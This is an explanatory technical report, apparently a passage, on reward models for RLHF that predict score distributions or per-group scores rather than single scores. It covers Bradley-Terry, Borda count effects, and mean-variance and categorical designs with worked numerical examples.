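# Reward models that predict score distributions for language model preferences

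## What does it mean for a reward model to predict a distribution of scores?

A reward model scores a language model's responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare sample responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a chatbot to write responses that score highly. Most reward models return one number per response, which can't represent the fact that people often disagree about which response is better. Since 2023, researchers have also built reward models that return either a score distribution, which is a range of possible scores with a probability for each, or a separate score for each group or user.

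### Scores from comparisons

The usual training data are pairwise comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer. Developers mostly turn these picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give its standard form:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

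Here r(a) is the score of response a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, to which each comparison adds −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a scores 2 and b scores 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator picks a with probability 0.73. If the annotator picks a, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the annotator picks b, it adds 1.31. Now suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 75 of them pick a. With a gap of 0 the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3 it is 0.80, because the model then gives b far too low a probability, and 25 annotators picked b. The best gap is log 3, or about 1.10, where the predicted share is 75% and the average loss is 0.56. The best gap would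 be the same if a single annotator, asked repeatedly, picked a three times in four.

This calculation uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data as well as 2 and 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data therefore determine the score function only up to a constant shift. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. Similarly, the position of a distribution learned from comparisons has meaning only relative to the distributions of other responses.

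Unlike the example, real datasets do not have 100 annotators for each pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. The training data therefore doesn't include a 75–25 split on any one pair, and the reward model has to infer it from choices about similar text.

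The same authors explain that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each response has one fixed true score, which each annotator perceives with some bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows the same standard logistic distribution for every pair. An ordinary reward model therefore already assumes that judgments vary, but by the same amount for every response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) starts from a loss that divides the score gap by a term for how much judgments of the two responses vary, and recovers the usual loss by setting every response's variance to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a model that gives each response a distribution of scores. A reward model that predicts a distribution keeps the idea that judgments vary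 around a score, and lets the amount of variation, and sometimes its shape, depend on the response.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The case for predicting a distribution of scores comes largely from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company runs a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions and asks its users which content they find helpful. Some of it covers the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer to read about something else. The reward model receives the text but not the reader's income, so it gives the grant information a low score, and training then steers the chatbot away from the topic.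 Most users gain a little, but low-income students lose advice they need to see how they could afford college.

For example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and the grant information is worth −1 to each of them and +20 to each of the others. The average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, yet in four out of five comparisons, users would prefer the response without the information.

Hidden context includes the annotator's identity in general, not just income, because developers usually pool the data anonymously. It also includes the instruction the annotator followed. HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset from the company Anthropic, combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both is not given the instruction behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count momentary noise in a person's judgment as hidden context.

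They then prove that a single-score reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scores response a above response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the average chance that people prefer it to the other candidate responses, with a tie against itself counted as one half. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century.

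Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This means that, for every response, the average win rate predicted by the model equals the average win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it does require ideal conditions, in which the choice shares for every pair of candidates are known and each response's score can take any value independently of the rest. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so the guarantee can fail badly. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward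 model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with three options to show how far the Borda count can differ from expected utility, the average of the values people place on a response.

| Response | Value to each person | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
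| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The people who value a at 10 all prefer it to b and c, so a wins 60% of its comparisons with each. Response b beats c for 90% of people. The Borda counts are (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57 for a, (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60 for b, and (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33 for c. This reverses the order of a and b. Majority preference explained the reversal in the Pell Grant case, but it can't here, because a majority prefers a to both b and c. The Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another, so those who value a at 10 add no more to its count than if they valued it at 3.1.

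Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on these shares gives scores of about 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c. The fitted model predicts that 54% of people prefer b to a, but 40% actually do. No three scores could reproduce all three shares. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in such cases, minimising the loss gives the scores whose predicted shares are closest on average to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The small gap between b and a can matter a good deal later. In the idealised form of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. At β = 10, this gap makes b more than four times as likely relative to a as it was before training.

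Whether b is the wrong winner is partly a question of values. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and a leaves 40% of people with nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The loss of information is harder to defend. Scores of 1.03 and 1.17 make the two responses look nearly equal in quality, and don't show that people are sharply split over a but almost agree about b.

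They also show that the learned order matches the order of expected utility when people's deviations from the average value are independent across responses and follow one common distribution (with a mild condition on its shape). In the example, the deviations for a are far wider than those for b, which a spread of fixed width cannot express. A distribution for a with 60% of its weight high and 40% low would express this, but comparisons may not fully determine such a distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, even the ranking by average reward cannot be learned.

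### What a spread can describe

A wide distribution could mean that people disagree with one another, that the same person gives different answers when asked again, or that the model has seen too little data. These causes need different remedies, but the literature does not always distinguish between them.

Disagreement here means a difference between people's preferences that remains however much data one collects. The resulting distribution of scores need not be a bell curve. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which introduces a more recent kind of score-distribution model, reports that annotators in two datasets often fell into clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering a little around a common mean.

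A person's inconsistency can produce the same pattern of choices even when people don't differ from one another. In the experiment behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that each person picks their favoured side with the same fixed probability every time, a repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a probability of 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In a dataset with one choice per pair, this inconsistency would look the same as one person in five firmly holding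 the opposite view. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample was only ten people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that work on diverse preferences tends to assume that annotations express preferences. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. Pairwise choices may well be more consistent than these ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so averaging over many people would not simply cancel out the inconsistency.

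Model uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more data would reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as a contrasting example. No amount of further data allows a better forecast than 50% heads, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the coin itself. Reward models have plenty of model uncertainty. For *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers attached ten heads to one frozen language model. Each head is a final layer that turns the language model's internal features into a score. All ten heads learned from the same data, but they scored the same responses differently.

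*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring this kind of uncertainty, sets out the standard way to separate it from randomness in the data. Take a group of models trained on the same task. The total variance of a predicted choice is the variance of the models' predictions plus the average variance that each model itself expects:

total variance = variance between models + average variance within each model

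Suppose every model in the group predicts that 50% of people prefer a. The variance between the models is then 0, and the variance within each is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If half of the models instead predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now between the models and only 0.09 is within them. In the first case, all of the variance comes from split opinion among people. In the second, most of it comes from disagreement between the models, which training on new comparisons should reduce.

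The models compared in this report are meant to represent disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their distributions do not represent uncertainty from limited data, and that a distribution need not shrink to a point even with unlimited data. However, their notion of hidden context includes noise in one person's judgment, so a spread learned from anonymous comparisons mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person. Because every real dataset is finite, the predicted spread is also an estimate that may be wrong, and the model's output does not show when it is.

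### A distribution for a response, or a reward function for a person

This report compares five designs. A mean-variance model's head outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each response. A categorical model spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores (ten in the experiments of Siththaranjan and colleagues), so its distribution can have two peaks. A quantile model learns from numerical ratings to predict the scores below which given shares of the distribution lie. The median, for instance, has half of the distribution below it. A mixture model contains a reward function and a weight for each of several groups of annotators. A variational latent-user model infers a short list of numbers, the latent user vector, from a user's past choices and takes it as an extra input, so the same response can score differently for different users.

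Mean-variance, categorical and quantile models describe each response separately. Mixture and latent-user models describe people, using a set of reward functions that can each score every response. You can calculate the distribution for a single response by scoring it with each function and weighting the results. But you can't recover the set of functions from separate distributions, because they don't show which high scores come from the same people.

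Suppose the college chatbot gives two answers that both explain the Pell Grant, the second a little more clearly. Low-income students, who are 20% of the users, value the first answer at 10 and the second at 11, while everyone else values them at 0 and 1. Every user therefore prefers the second answer. But the mean-variance and categorical models of Siththaranjan and colleagues compute the chance of a preference as if one score were drawn at random from each answer's distribution separately. In 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases, this pairs a 10 for the first answer with a 1 for the second, so the predicted share preferring the second answer is 84% instead of 100%. With one reward function for each income group, the prediction stays at 100%.

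The more useful kind of output depends on the decision. A wide distribution for the grant information would show the company that its users disagree about it, which may be enough reason to investigate before training the model to avoid the topic. But to decide which students should see the information, the company needs scores that depend on the student.

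## How does a mean-variance model learn a spread from comparisons?

An annotator who compares two responses only picks one and doesn't report how widely opinions vary. A mean-variance model has to learn both the mean and the spread of each response's scores from these picks. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one as part of distributional preference learning (DPL), their name for training a reward model to output score distributions.

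### Two outputs and one loss

The mean-variance model is built from LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, by replacing its final layer with a head that has two outputs. The first is the mean of the response's score distribution, m(a). The softplus function, log(1 + e^x), turns the second into a positive number, which is used as the standard deviation, s(a). About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

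To predict a choice, the model treats it as a draw of one score for each response, in which the higher score wins. If the two draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is m(a) − m(b), and its variance (the square of its deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

P(a preferred to b) = Φ(z), with z = (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)

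where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and deviation 1, that lies below z. When an annotator picks a, the comparison adds −log Φ(z) to the loss.

Suppose the means are 1 for a and 0 for b.

| | Both deviations 0.5 | Deviation of a raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that a wins | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Loss if the annotator picks a | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Loss if the annotator picks b | 2.54 | 1.16 |
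| Average loss if 75% pick a | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The wider spread raises the loss slightly each time an annotator picks a and lowers it much more each time one picks b. With a quarter of annotators picking b, the wider spread lowers the total loss.

If every response has the same deviation, the mean-variance model is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is related to the Bradley-Terry model but assumes normally distributed noise in each judgment. Sun derives the Bradley-Terry loss from a loss that is almost the same but uses a logistic curve instead of the cumulative normal curve, Φ. He interprets the second output as how hard a response is to evaluate, and compares a reward model without that output to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. People's choices alone can't distinguish a response that confuses everyone from one that divides people.

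### What widens and narrows the spread

Training changes each output in the direction that lowers the loss. For the deviation of a, the slope of the loss is

[φ(z) / Φ(z)] × (m(chosen) − m(rejected)) × s(a) / S³

Here S is √(s(a)² + s(b)²), φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and z is now calculated with the chosen response first. Every factor except the difference in means is positive, so the slope has the same sign as that difference. Training therefore narrows the spread when the annotator picks the response with the higher mean, which makes the slope positive, and widens it when the annotator picks the other one, which makes the slope negative.

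The two effects differ greatly in size. With means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations at 0.5, the slope is 0.23 when the annotator picks a and −2.64 when the annotator picks b, so one surprising pick offsets about twelve expected ones. The effects cancel out when 92% of annotators pick a, the share the model already predicts.

A surprising pick widens the predicted spreads of both responses, because the slope for b is the same as for a except that s(b) replaces s(a). One pair doesn't provide enough information to determine which response is contentious, or even to distinguish a wide spread from a small difference in means. If 75% of people prefer a to b, a difference of 1 with a combined deviation S of 1.48 and a difference of 0.67 with a combined deviation of 1 both fit perfectly. Evidence about the spread has to come from comparisons of the same response, or similar text, with several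 others.

The three responses in the earlier Borda count example show how this works. There, 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. The best Bradley-Terry scores give 46%, 74% and 76%, and rank b first. Now give a mean-variance model these outputs:

| Response | Mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 20 |
| b | 1.8 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

The mean-variance model predicts probabilities of 58%, 62% and 90% for the comparisons, and its means rank *a* first, as expected utility does. The wide spread allows *a* to have the highest mean and still lose 40% of its comparisons.

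The size of that spread is less reliable. a's deviation is about 8 times b's in the values behind the example, but 20 times b's in this fit. Raising a's mean to 26 and its deviation to 100 fits even better, with all three predictions within half a percentage point of the true shares. Each person values a either far above both other responses or below both, and a bell curve can approximate that split only if it is extremely wide. With these shares, the loss keeps falling as a's distribution widens, so the comparisons put no upper limit on its deviation.

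### No fixed zero and no fixed unit

Adding the same number to every mean leaves every prediction unchanged, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. In a mean-variance model, multiplying all means and deviations by the same positive number also leaves predictions unchanged, because the difference in means and the combined deviation scale by the same factor and z stays the same. For example, means of 1 and 0 with deviations of 0.5 give a probability of 0.92, and so do means of 10 and 0 with deviations of 5. Rescaling the scores in a Bradley-Terry model does change its predictions, because the fixed width of its logistic curve sets the unit. In a mean-variance model, a deviation is therefore large or small only relative to other deviations and to differences between means.

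Like the shift, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. So a predicted standard deviation of 2 for an answer to a tax question and 1 for a poem doesn't show that people disagree more about the tax answer. In practice one network produces all the outputs, and its shared parameters probably keep the scales of similar prompts close, but the loss doesn't require this.

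This matters for any measure that pools prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

A low r² indicates that much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. Shifting or scaling all scores in the dataset by the same amount doesn't change r². But adding 100 to every mean for half of the prompts would move r² close to 1 without changing any predicted choice.

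### When the two scores move together

The loss assumes that the score of a is independent of the score of b, which is false when the same people like both responses, as with the two Pell Grant answers. Suppose everyone scores a 0.1 above b, and the scores of each response have a standard deviation of 1 across people. Everyone prefers a, but a model with the correct means and standard deviations computes z = 0.1 / √2 = 0.07 and predicts that only 53% of people do.

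When every annotator prefers response a to response b, training on each comparison narrows both spreads or pushes the means apart, until the predicted probability of choosing a approaches 100%. The model then predicts the choice correctly, but its standard deviations no longer describe how people's scores vary.

Adding comparisons with a third response can lead the model to assign the spread to the wrong response. Suppose b's average score is 0, and everyone scores a third response, c, at 0. Then 100% of people prefer a to b, 54% prefer a to c, and 50% prefer b to c. A model with independent scores can reproduce all three shares by giving a and b almost no spread and giving c a standard deviation of 1. It would flag c as the divisive response, even though everyone scores c the same. More data of this kind can't correct the error, because each choice depends only on the difference between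 one person's two scores. People who differ only in how much they dislike c would make the same choices as people who agree on c but differ in how much they like a and b.

The error can also go the other way. If one response answers a risky question and the other refuses, people who like the first may dislike the second. With means of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 1 and perfectly opposed tastes, 69% of people prefer the first response, but the independent model predicts 76%.

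### Ties, strong preferences and a correlation term

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, a paper first posted in October 2024, change the mean-variance model in three ways. First, they add a correlation, ρ, between the two scores. A correlation of 0 means that the scores are independent, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. The variance of the difference becomes

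S² = s(a)² + s(b)² − 2ρ × s(a) × s(b)

so a high correlation makes the difference less variable than either score may be alone. They set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant η between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that annotators give similar responses similar scores, and often call them equal.

Second, they predict how strongly annotators prefer a response. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. The same limits apply in the other direction when b scores higher. For the earlier means of 1 and 0, with no correlation, the bell curve gives these shares:

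| Label | Both deviations 0.5 | Deviation of a raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a significantly better | 24% | 40% |
| a slightly better | 52% | 19% |
| Tie | 22% | 17% |
| b slightly better | 2% | 12% |
| b significantly better | 0% | 11% |

A wide spread now produces a recognisable pattern of strong preferences on both sides, which a record of only the winners would not show. The limits also fix the unit of the scale, since multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 would turn most of the ties into significant preferences.

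Third, Zhang and colleagues train on all annotators' labels for a pair at once. Their loss is the KL divergence between these labels and the predicted shares. Suppose two of four annotators find response a significantly better, one finds it slightly better, and one finds response b significantly better. The loss is 0.69 for the narrow model in the table and 0.39 for the wide one. Both values include an adjustment that Zhang and colleagues make so that no label has a probability of zero: they add 0.05 to each predicted share and rescale. The model can thus learn the spread from actual disagreement over one pair, instead of having to infer it from single choices about similar text.

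In the example where everyone scores a 0.1 above b, every annotator would now report a tie, because 0.1 is well below the limit. With η at 1, the correlation is 1, the difference doesn't vary, and the model correctly predicts a tie for everyone. With η at 0.5, it predicts ties for 38% of annotators, and with η at 0, for 28%. The researchers tried these three values and kept whichever worked best on development data, so the final model could have no correlation at all.

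The tie rate is also a crude measure of correlation. It is never negative, so it can't represent the opposed tastes of people comparing an answer with a refusal. The correlation is available only in training, because new pairs have no annotators. At test time the researchers use only the means and standard deviations.

This approach needs data that most preference datasets lack. The researchers used MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. HelpSteer2 annotators rate each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. Replacing Φ with a logistic curve and adding 0.1 to every predicted deviation both made training more stable.

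The new model outperforms one trained with the DPL loss at predicting choices and at finding pairs that annotators disagree on. But the two models differ in how they treat correlation, in their labels and in their loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the independence assumption.

### PURM: a spread on top of the Bradley-Terry model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, keep the independence assumption and change how a difference in scores becomes a choice. Their model, PURM, also gives each response a mean and a deviation. But where DPL lets the higher score win outright, PURM applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the two scores and averages the result over all the scores that could occur:

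P(a preferred to b) = average of σ(t), with t drawn from a bell curve with mean m(a) − m(b) and variance s(a)² + s(b)²

Here σ is the logistic function. This average has no simple formula, so training estimates it by sampling values of t. It then minimises the negative log of the probability of the recorded choice. Each sample is the mean plus the combined deviation times a random number, so one can calculate how a small change in either output would affect the loss.

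With no spread, PURM is the Bradley-Terry model, and means of 1 and 0 give the first response a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Standard deviations of 0.5 for both responses lower this to 0.71, and raising the first to 2 lowers it to 0.65. As in DPL, training narrows the spread when the chosen response has the higher mean and widens it when the chosen response has the lower one. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out above zero, so a wider range of differences lowers the average probability. Below zero the curve bends the other way, so a wider range raises it.

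The logistic curve also gives PURM's scores a fixed unit, so multiplying the means and deviations in the example by 10 raises the prediction from 0.71 to about 0.92. PURM's spread therefore represents only the variation beyond what the Bradley-Terry model already assumes, whereas DPL's represents all the variation, so the two models' deviations aren't directly comparable.

PURM doesn't use the deviation itself as its measure of uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues argue that a response with a wide spread can still have a clear rank if its mean is far from all the others. They instead measure how much two score distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

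BC = √(2 s(a) s(b) / (s(a)² + s(b)²)) × exp(−(m(a) − m(b))² / (4(s(a)² + s(b)²)))

The overlap between two score distributions is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. PURM measures a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of many other responses. When PURM is used to train a chatbot, the other responses are ones the chatbot recently produced, and the reward is the mean score minus a multiple of the uncertainty.

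Overlap can be a misleading measure of disagreement. Two responses with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 have an overlap of 1. If the first divides people and its standard deviation rises to 2, the overlap falls to 0.69. A divisive response of average quality can therefore look less uncertain than a bland one. The comparison set also includes responses to other prompts, whose means could all be higher or lower without affecting the training loss. Overlap thus measures how hard it is to rank a response among others on a scale that the comparisons only partly determine.

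### URM: a spread learned from ratings

*RewardUQ* groups DPL and PURM with a third model, URM, as methods that estimate a mean and a variance. But *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains URM's variance on ratings, not comparisons. The ratings come from HelpSteer2 and cover several attributes of each response, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. URM predicts a separate bell curve for each attribute, combines the scores in a weighted sum, and adds up the variances to measure uncertainty.

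They tried two losses. One is the negative log of the probability that the predicted bell curve assigns to the actual rating R. Apart from a constant, each attribute adds

log s + (R − m)² / (2s²)

Training on a rating widens the predicted spread when the rating is more than one standard deviation from the predicted mean and narrows it when the rating is closer. Ratings of 1 and 5 for the same response would push the standard deviation towards 2, and two ratings of 3 would push it towards 0. The rating scale also fixes the zero and the unit of the scores, both of which DPL leaves undetermined.

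The other loss is the squared distance between the rating and a score drawn from the bell curve. On average this equals (R − m)² + s², so reducing the standard deviation s always lowers the loss, however much the ratings vary. The standard deviations shrank to around 0.01. The model trained with this loss ranked responses better on a standard benchmark, but Lou and colleagues used the first loss wherever they needed the variance.

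URM still uses comparisons, but the head that outputs its variances learns only from the ratings. That head is new, whereas the language model starts with the weights of an existing reward model, such as Skywork-RM, a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. An optional layer that sets how much each attribute counts also learns from comparisons, but the researchers freeze the variance head before they train this layer.

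Even ratings reveal disagreement only if the dataset keeps each annotator's rating. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 combined the annotators' ratings and left out examples with high disagreement. They obtained the individual ratings from its creators. If URM used the original release, a response rated 1 and 5 by two annotators would look the same as one that both rated 3. URM's variance would describe how hard the combined rating is to predict from the text.

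## How does a categorical model learn a distribution from comparisons?

A mean-variance model can only shift, widen or narrow a bell curve, even if people's opinions are distributed differently. In the categorical version of DPL, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the bell curve with a probability for each score on a fixed list. The model learns these probabilities from the same pairwise comparisons.

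### Ten scores and a sum over pairs

The list has ten scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The head has ten outputs, f₁ to f₁₀, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ(a) = e^(fᵢ(a)) / (e^(f₁(a)) + … + e^(f₁₀(a)))

The model predicts a choice by treating it as an independent draw of one score for each response, as the mean-variance model does. There are only 100 possible pairs of draws, so it can add them all up:

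P(a preferred to b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) × pⱼ(b) × w(i, j)

Here w(i, j) is 1 if score i is higher than score j, 0 if it is lower, and ½ if they are equal. Ties need a rule because two draws from a list of ten scores are often equal, while two draws from bell curves almost never are. Counting a tie as half a win for each response makes the two predicted shares add up to 100%. The loss is again the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice.

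Suppose a smaller head has only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and responses a and b both start with a third of their probability on each score. Against b, a score of 1 would win 83% of the time, 0.5 would win 50% and 0 would win 17%. If the annotator picks a, training moves some of a's probability from the score 0 to the score 1, because 1 wins more often than a does overall and 0 wins less often. It also moves some of b's probability from 1 to 0. A response's distribution can develop two peaks if the response sometimes beats strong rivals and sometimes loses to weak ones, because no single score in the middle would predict both results.

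To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the average entropy of the distributions from the loss. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 when one score has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten scores have equal shares. This entropy bonus can widen the distributions even when nobody disagrees. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. The model could put a at 1 and b at 0, but it could also spread a evenly over the top five scores and b over the bottom five, and a score drawn for a would still always be higher than one drawn for b. The bonus gives the wider option a lower loss, and each response then has a standard deviation of 0.16.

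### Only the order of the scores counts

Suppose the three-score head puts half of response a's probability at 0 and half at 1, and all of response b's at 0.5. Both responses have a mean of 0.5. Each wins half the time, so the loss is 0.69 whichever one the annotator picks.

If the middle score changes from 0.5 to 0.9, it is still between 0 and 1, so each response still wins half the time and the loss is still 0.69. But b's mean rises to 0.9, while a's stays at 0.5. The standard deviation can change too. For a response with half its probability on the middle score and half on the top one, it falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

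The loss and the entropy bonus depend only on the order of the scores, not on their values. Replacing the ten scores after training with any other increasing list would change the means and variances but not the predicted choices. In the mean-variance model, the scores are determined except for a shift and a multiplier, because the assumed bell shape ties the distances between scores to win rates.

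Even if the scores are evenly spaced, the comparisons may not determine which of the ten scores a response should get. In the earlier Borda count example, 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. In both of the following fits, a has 40% of its probability at 0 and 60% at 1.

| | b and c placed low | b and c placed high |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of b | 10% at 1/9, 90% at 3/9 | 10% at 6/9, 90% at 8/9 |
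| Distribution of c | 100% at 2/9 | 100% at 7/9 |
| Mean of a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean of b | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Mean of c | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Both fits reproduce all three shares exactly. The means rank a first, as expected utility does, when b and c are placed low, but rank it last when b and c are placed high. The entropy is the same in both fits. The bonus would favour whichever placement leaves more room to spread the peaks out, but that room does not depend on how much people value the responses.

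Ranking by a quantile avoids some of this problem. Ranking by the median puts a first, b second and c third in both fits. The 1% quantile, which Siththaranjan and colleagues use to score responses cautiously, gives the reverse order in both. Replacing the ten scores with another increasing list can't change either ranking.

### Shapes that a bell curve cannot take

A categorical head has the advantage of fitting the Borda count example exactly, representing a's 60–40 split with two peaks. The bell curve's width had no upper limit in that example, but the categorical head's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 because its scores range from 0 to 1.

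A categorical model can also represent a majority cycle, in which response a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a. This happens, for example, if a is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, b is equally likely to score 1, 6 or 8, and c is equally likely to score 3, 5 or 7. Each of the three wins then occurs in 56% of draws. Real majorities can form such cycles. The Bradley-Terry model and independent bell curves can't reproduce them, because in those models the response with the higher mean always wins more than half of the comparisons between two responses.

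Any hidden context can produce two peaks in a score distribution, so they don't necessarily represent two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment with artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either zero or twice the number, depending on a coin flip that the model did not receive. DPL correctly gave the options above 0.8 wide distributions. The coin flip could stand for a difference between people or for one person's erratic judgment.

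In another example, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset whose prompts mostly reveal whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They therefore had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The score distribution for a useful answer to a dangerous request could then have one peak at a high score for helpfulness and another at a low score for harmlessness, even if all annotators shared the same values.

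Two groups with different preferences don't always produce two peaks in the predicted distribution. If low-income students value an answer at 20 and everyone else values it at 10, but nobody values any competing answer above 5, the answer wins every comparison, so the loss doesn't train the model to separate the groups.

### Training on ratings instead

Like URM, Zhang and colleagues' categorical model is trained on ratings, which fix each response's place on the scale. The model predicts what share of HelpSteer2 annotators gave a response each rating from 1 to 5, and its loss is the KL divergence between the actual and the predicted shares. Suppose two of four annotators rate a response 1 and the other two rate it 5. Predicting 20% for every rating gives a loss of 0.92. Predicting 40% each for 1 and 5, and spreading the remaining 20% over 2, 3 and 4, gives a loss of 0.22.

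Zhang and colleagues rank responses by their average predicted rating, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. The predicted share of each rating doesn't depend on this assumption.

The categorical model's measure of disagreement is the predicted probability of a 1 multiplied by that of a 5. The product is largest, at 0.25, when the model predicts that half of the annotators will give a 1 and half a 5. It is 0 when the model predicts that half will give a 2 and half a 4, so it measures only extreme splits. But it detected disagreement in HelpSteer2 better than the mean-variance model did.

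A strict annotator may give a 3 wherever a lenient one gives a 4, so a classifier trained on their ratings would learn a spread even if the two rank all responses identically and would agree on every comparison. HelpSteer2 had roughly 1,000 annotators, who labelled about 75 examples each on average, and the model's input doesn't include who gave which rating.

### A loss that depends on distance

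KL divergence doesn't depend on how far apart two ratings are. If everyone rates a response 5, a model that wrongly puts 20% of its probability on 4 has the same loss as one that puts that 20% on 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, designed a loss that penalises the second error more. Their model, the Distributional Preference Reward Model, predicts what share of people would put a response in each of six categories. The researchers set a reward for each category by hand:

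| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

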